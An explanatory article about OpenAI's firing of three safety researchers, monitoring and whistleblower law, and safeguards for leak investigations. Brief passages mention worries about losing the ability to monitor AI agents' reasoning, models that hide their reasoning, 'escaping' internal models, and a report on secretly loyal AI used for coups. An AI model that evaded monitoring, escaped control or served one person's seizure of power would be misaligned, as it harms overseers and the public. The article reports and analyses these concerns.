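At least two of the three had work reasons to talk to Greenblatt. OpenAI had agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, conduct a limited inquiry into the Hugging Face hack, and had named Korbak to the team working with METR. METR contracted Greenblatt to help. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's Slack as well as Signal. Balesni was trying to persuade AI companies not to adopt designs that hide a model's reasoning. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss this with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing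 it.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to the statement carried by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company's investigation found a breach that went beyond what the researchers described in their public letter. OpenAI denied firing them for raising safety concerns and said it had never fired anyone for that. It hasn't published details of the breach.

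The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company and received no written explanation for their firing. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni wrote that the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. Both posts appear in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak believes the company really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' thinking.

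Wang says OpenAI told her it dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, it hadn't done so, and she reported herself after opening a sensitive message by mistake. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves the reason for her dismissal unclear. If Wang's account is right, OpenAI broke the rule of least privilege by leaving her with access she didn't need or want.

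### What the record supports

Both sides agree that Korbak used Signal to talk to Greenblatt and that OpenAI hadn't approved the app. The company says this wasn't its only reason for the firings. A lab may reasonably forbid disappearing messages for work, since investigators can't check them later, but using them is poor evidence of a leak. If investigators start with odds of 1 to 20 that a particular person leaked, and 90% of leakers and 60% of innocent safety researchers use disappearing messages, learning that the person uses them raises the odds only to about 1 to 13. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, so the 60% may not be far off.

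No public evidence shows that any of the three passed on a secret, or that OpenAI used the investigation as a pretext. The researchers base their claim about motive on the timing and on their record of criticism, and outsiders can't examine the findings OpenAI relies on. The company's silence fits either account, because an employer with good evidence might withhold it to protect former employees' privacy or to avoid a lawsuit.

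Both accounts could also be partly true. A sincere search for a leaker would naturally start with people who talk to outsiders, and at an AI lab many of those people work on safety. Balesni said part of him wished it had been "just a badly executed investigation", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

The effect on other staff depends on what they believe happened. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. He is in a dispute with the company, but the fear would be understandable even if OpenAI had good grounds for the firings, because remaining staff can't tell which conduct led to them. The three researchers' letter, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. When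 Anthropic agreed to let METR in that October, it gave its staff a clearer rule, telling them to share information with METR except in listed categories, such as model architectures.

### Outside assessors and staff testimony

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted answers by 13 November.

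On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to back away from outside scrutiny, but it did not back away entirely. In September Altman had pledged to give assessors the same access as employees, but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that the agreements are narrower. OpenAI can choose which staff Apollo speaks to, and Transluce can speak only to researchers the company has approved.

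Apollo's terms, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also let it publish information from employee discussions only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal. The terms protect the company from rumours and accidental leaks, and the right to report a refusal is useful, but the terms do little for an employee whose manager would have to confirm the story. Wang said she worried that staff would be too afraid to tell the auditors what was really going on.

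Assessors could reduce that fear by choosing the interviewees themselves and speaking to many more people than they need. If they interviewed 40 people and used evidence from five, managers would find it harder to work out who said what.

### What American law protects

California's SB 53 has protected some AI whistleblowers since January 2026. It covers employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. They are protected when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone at the company with power over them or power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) criticises the second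 threshold, which covers only risks that could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also give staff an anonymous internal channel.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect more people and more kinds of report. It would cover current and former employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the conduct behind it is legal. It would also cover reports that weak security could let a foreign entity steal AI technology, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Leopold Aschenbrenner warned OpenAI's board of a similar danger before the company fired him in 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside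 researchers.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November. He and Senator Chris Coons have proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill clearly covers disclosures to a private evaluator such as METR, so a lab's own rules matter most for those disclosures.

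American law puts few limits on the monitoring itself. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts interception of messages but allows it with consent, which employers usually get by having staff sign a policy. New York requires employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring. California generally bars employers from demanding to see personal messages, but lets them ask for messages they reasonably believe are relevant to a misconduct investigation, provided they use the messages only for that investigation. This exception could cover a request to see Signal chats, but it doesn't let an employer browse the rest of a phone.

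The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over their working conditions, whether or not they have a union, and employers may not spy on such activity. The Act excludes supervisors and probably wouldn't cover a complaint only about danger to the public. In 2022 the labour board's top lawyer proposed treating some intrusive monitoring as presumptively illegal, but a successor withdrew the proposal in 2025.

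### Stricter rules in Europe

EU law gives employees at a lab's European offices considerably more protection. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an employer needs a legal basis for monitoring, must tell staff what it collects and why, and may not later use the data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. Employees can't easily refuse their employer, so consent is rarely a good basis, and companies usually have to show that their security interest outweighs the intrusion. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, such as dismissal by algorithm. A separate directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to provide a reporting channel that keeps the reporter's identity from unauthorised staff.

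Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to inferences from biometric signals such as faces, voices and typing patterns. According to the European Commission's guidelines, it doesn't cover inferences from text alone. A lab therefore can't use camera software to look for nervous engineers in its Dublin office, but the ban wouldn't by itself stop it from scanning their messages for anger.

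The EU AI Act also classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour as high-risk. Employers using such systems will have to tell workers in advance, assign trained people to oversee them and keep their logs for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It isn't settled whether they will cover a tool that only looks for stolen files, but a tool that scores each employee's general behaviour would be hard to exclude.

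### Executives and investigators are insiders too

Executives often have wide access, and they can order other people to make exceptions for them. They are also obvious targets for foreign intelligence services. A security team that reports to the chief executive could hardly run an inquiry into the chief executive.

Investigators also have unusual power because they can read data that other staff can't. In December 2022 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, admitted that employees searching for the source of leaks had improperly obtained data on journalists' TikTok accounts to find out whether the journalists had been near ByteDance staff. In 2013 the National Security Agency's inspector general told Congress of a dozen cases of deliberate misuse over the previous decade, several of which involved employees looking up partners or former partners. An investigator at a lab could do the same, sell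 what they found, or suppress an alert about a friend.

These cases support a broader argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) for the research organisation Forethought. They point out that people who seized power in the past needed many others to cooperate, from soldiers to officials, and that any of them could refuse. Advanced AI could do that work instead. Davidson and colleagues worry about a few leaders having exclusive access to the most capable models, and about someone secretly training a model to be loyal to one person. The danger is greater with internal versions that lack the usual refusals. Researchers use such versions in evaluations, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. Controls that keep junior staff away from these models but let a chief executive waive the rules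 shut out the people most likely to notice misuse or object to it.

Directors, investors and governments provide some restraint on a lab's leaders, but they can act only on what they learn, often from staff. A stronger argument for limiting access to the weights is that, on the earlier theft figures, giving them to many more people would add too much risk of theft for the sake of having more witnesses. People can notice misuse from logs and test results without being able to copy the model. Davidson and colleagues themselves want strong security, because a rogue employee or an outside hacker could also plant a secret loyalty.

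The argument is therefore strongest against exempting lab leaders from the rules other staff follow. Nobody has publicly shown that lab leaders have attempted anything like a coup, but applying the same rules to them would take little time. If five executives each needed a 15-minute approval twice a week, the weekly total would be two and a half hours of staff time.

### How to limit an investigation

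A lab that suspects a leak could set these limits on its own inquiry:

1. **Define the purpose in writing.** Security staff may use logs to investigate theft, sabotage and the disclosure of listed secrets, but not to assess performance or find out who criticised the company. The policy also names the outside groups staff may talk to, the topics and the approved apps.
2. **Keep a separate reporting channel.** Reports go to a board committee or an outside firm, on systems that the lab's security team and administrators can't read. Staff can use it from personal devices, because a record of someone visiting the site from a company laptop could expose them.
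3. **Require approval before naming a suspect.** Alerts carry a code instead of a name. To learn the name or open someone's messages, investigators need permission from a lawyer and a second person outside security. In an emergency they can suspend the account at once and seek permission within a day.
4. **Log the investigators' searches.** Every search needs a case number, and the record goes somewhere investigators can't edit. Someone from another department checks a random sample.
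5. **Give notice and a right of appeal.** The employee receives written reasons and can respond before anyone decides on dismissal. The lab can delay notice while the person might destroy evidence.
6. **Let outsiders audit the process.** The auditor chooses which cases to examine, including cases about executives, and reports to the board.

Limits on the purpose of monitoring matter because dissent is much more common than theft. Wang estimated that the 1,386 people who signed a petition for slower AI development made up 8–10% of frontier lab employees. Her percentage is a guess, but treating open criticism as a warning sign would put hundreds of honest people under suspicion.

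Someone could use a reporting channel to steal information. The lab can limit the channel to short text messages and have the recipient view any supporting files in a secure room. A short message can still carry an algorithmic insight, so the lab also needs to vet recipients.

In the third step, the approvers should know if a suspect has recently reported a problem, but telling them would break confidentiality. The person who runs the reporting channel could privately check each suspect's name and pass any match to an outside investigator without giving a reason. If only whistleblowers' cases were transferred, the transfer would expose them, so a random share of other cases should also go to the investigator.

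Appeals cost little compared with the harm of a wrongful dismissal. A month's paid suspension for someone earning $400,000 a year costs about $33,000 in salary. The lab can remove the person's access, including to model weights, on the first day and still give them a fair hearing.

Auditors should check whether employees who have raised safety concerns are investigated more often than other staff. Suppose 5% of employees have raised one. If the lab opens ten investigations of named employees, three or more would involve people from that group by chance only about 1% of the time. There might be an innocent explanation, such as safety staff talking to outsiders more often, but the auditor would know which cases to examine.

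### What labs have published, and whether it works

Labs have published more about reporting channels than about investigations. OpenAI released its policy on raising concerns, which includes an anonymous hotline, in 2024 after a dispute over exit agreements that would have stopped departing staff from criticising the company. Sayidali and colleagues recount that one researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign. In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that only OpenAI, of the seven companies assessed, had published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic's safety policy has promised anonymous reporting of violations, protection from retaliation and a route to the board if the complaint concerns the officer in charge of the policy.

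No frontier lab is known to have published rules for approving an investigation of a named employee, a system for checking investigators' searches, or the number of people it investigates. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that labs report how they flag and review employees, and how many they flag, as far as privacy law allows. It suggests giving these details to regulators confidentially, because publishing them could help a thief. California receives private risk reports under SB 53, but according to Transformer, a single science adviser reviews them and the law sets no minimum standard for their content. Illinois will require outside audits from January 2028, but only of whether companies follow their own safety plans.

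The best evidence that reporting channels help comes from other industries. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied more than a million reports at American public companies. Companies whose staff used the channels more had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid about 20% less in settlements. The channels may not explain the whole difference, because well-run companies may get both more reports and fewer lawsuits.

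There is less evidence on search logs. In one of the NSA cases, a review of the logs caught an employee four days after he had looked up a former girlfriend's email addresses. Others were discovered only because the employees confessed, some of them years later, so keeping logs is not enough unless someone regularly reads them.

A lab could test whether its reporting channel protects anonymity. An outside auditor could arrange for volunteers to file invented reports, then ask the security team to identify the senders using all its usual tools. If the team succeeds, the channel isn't safe for real whistleblowers.
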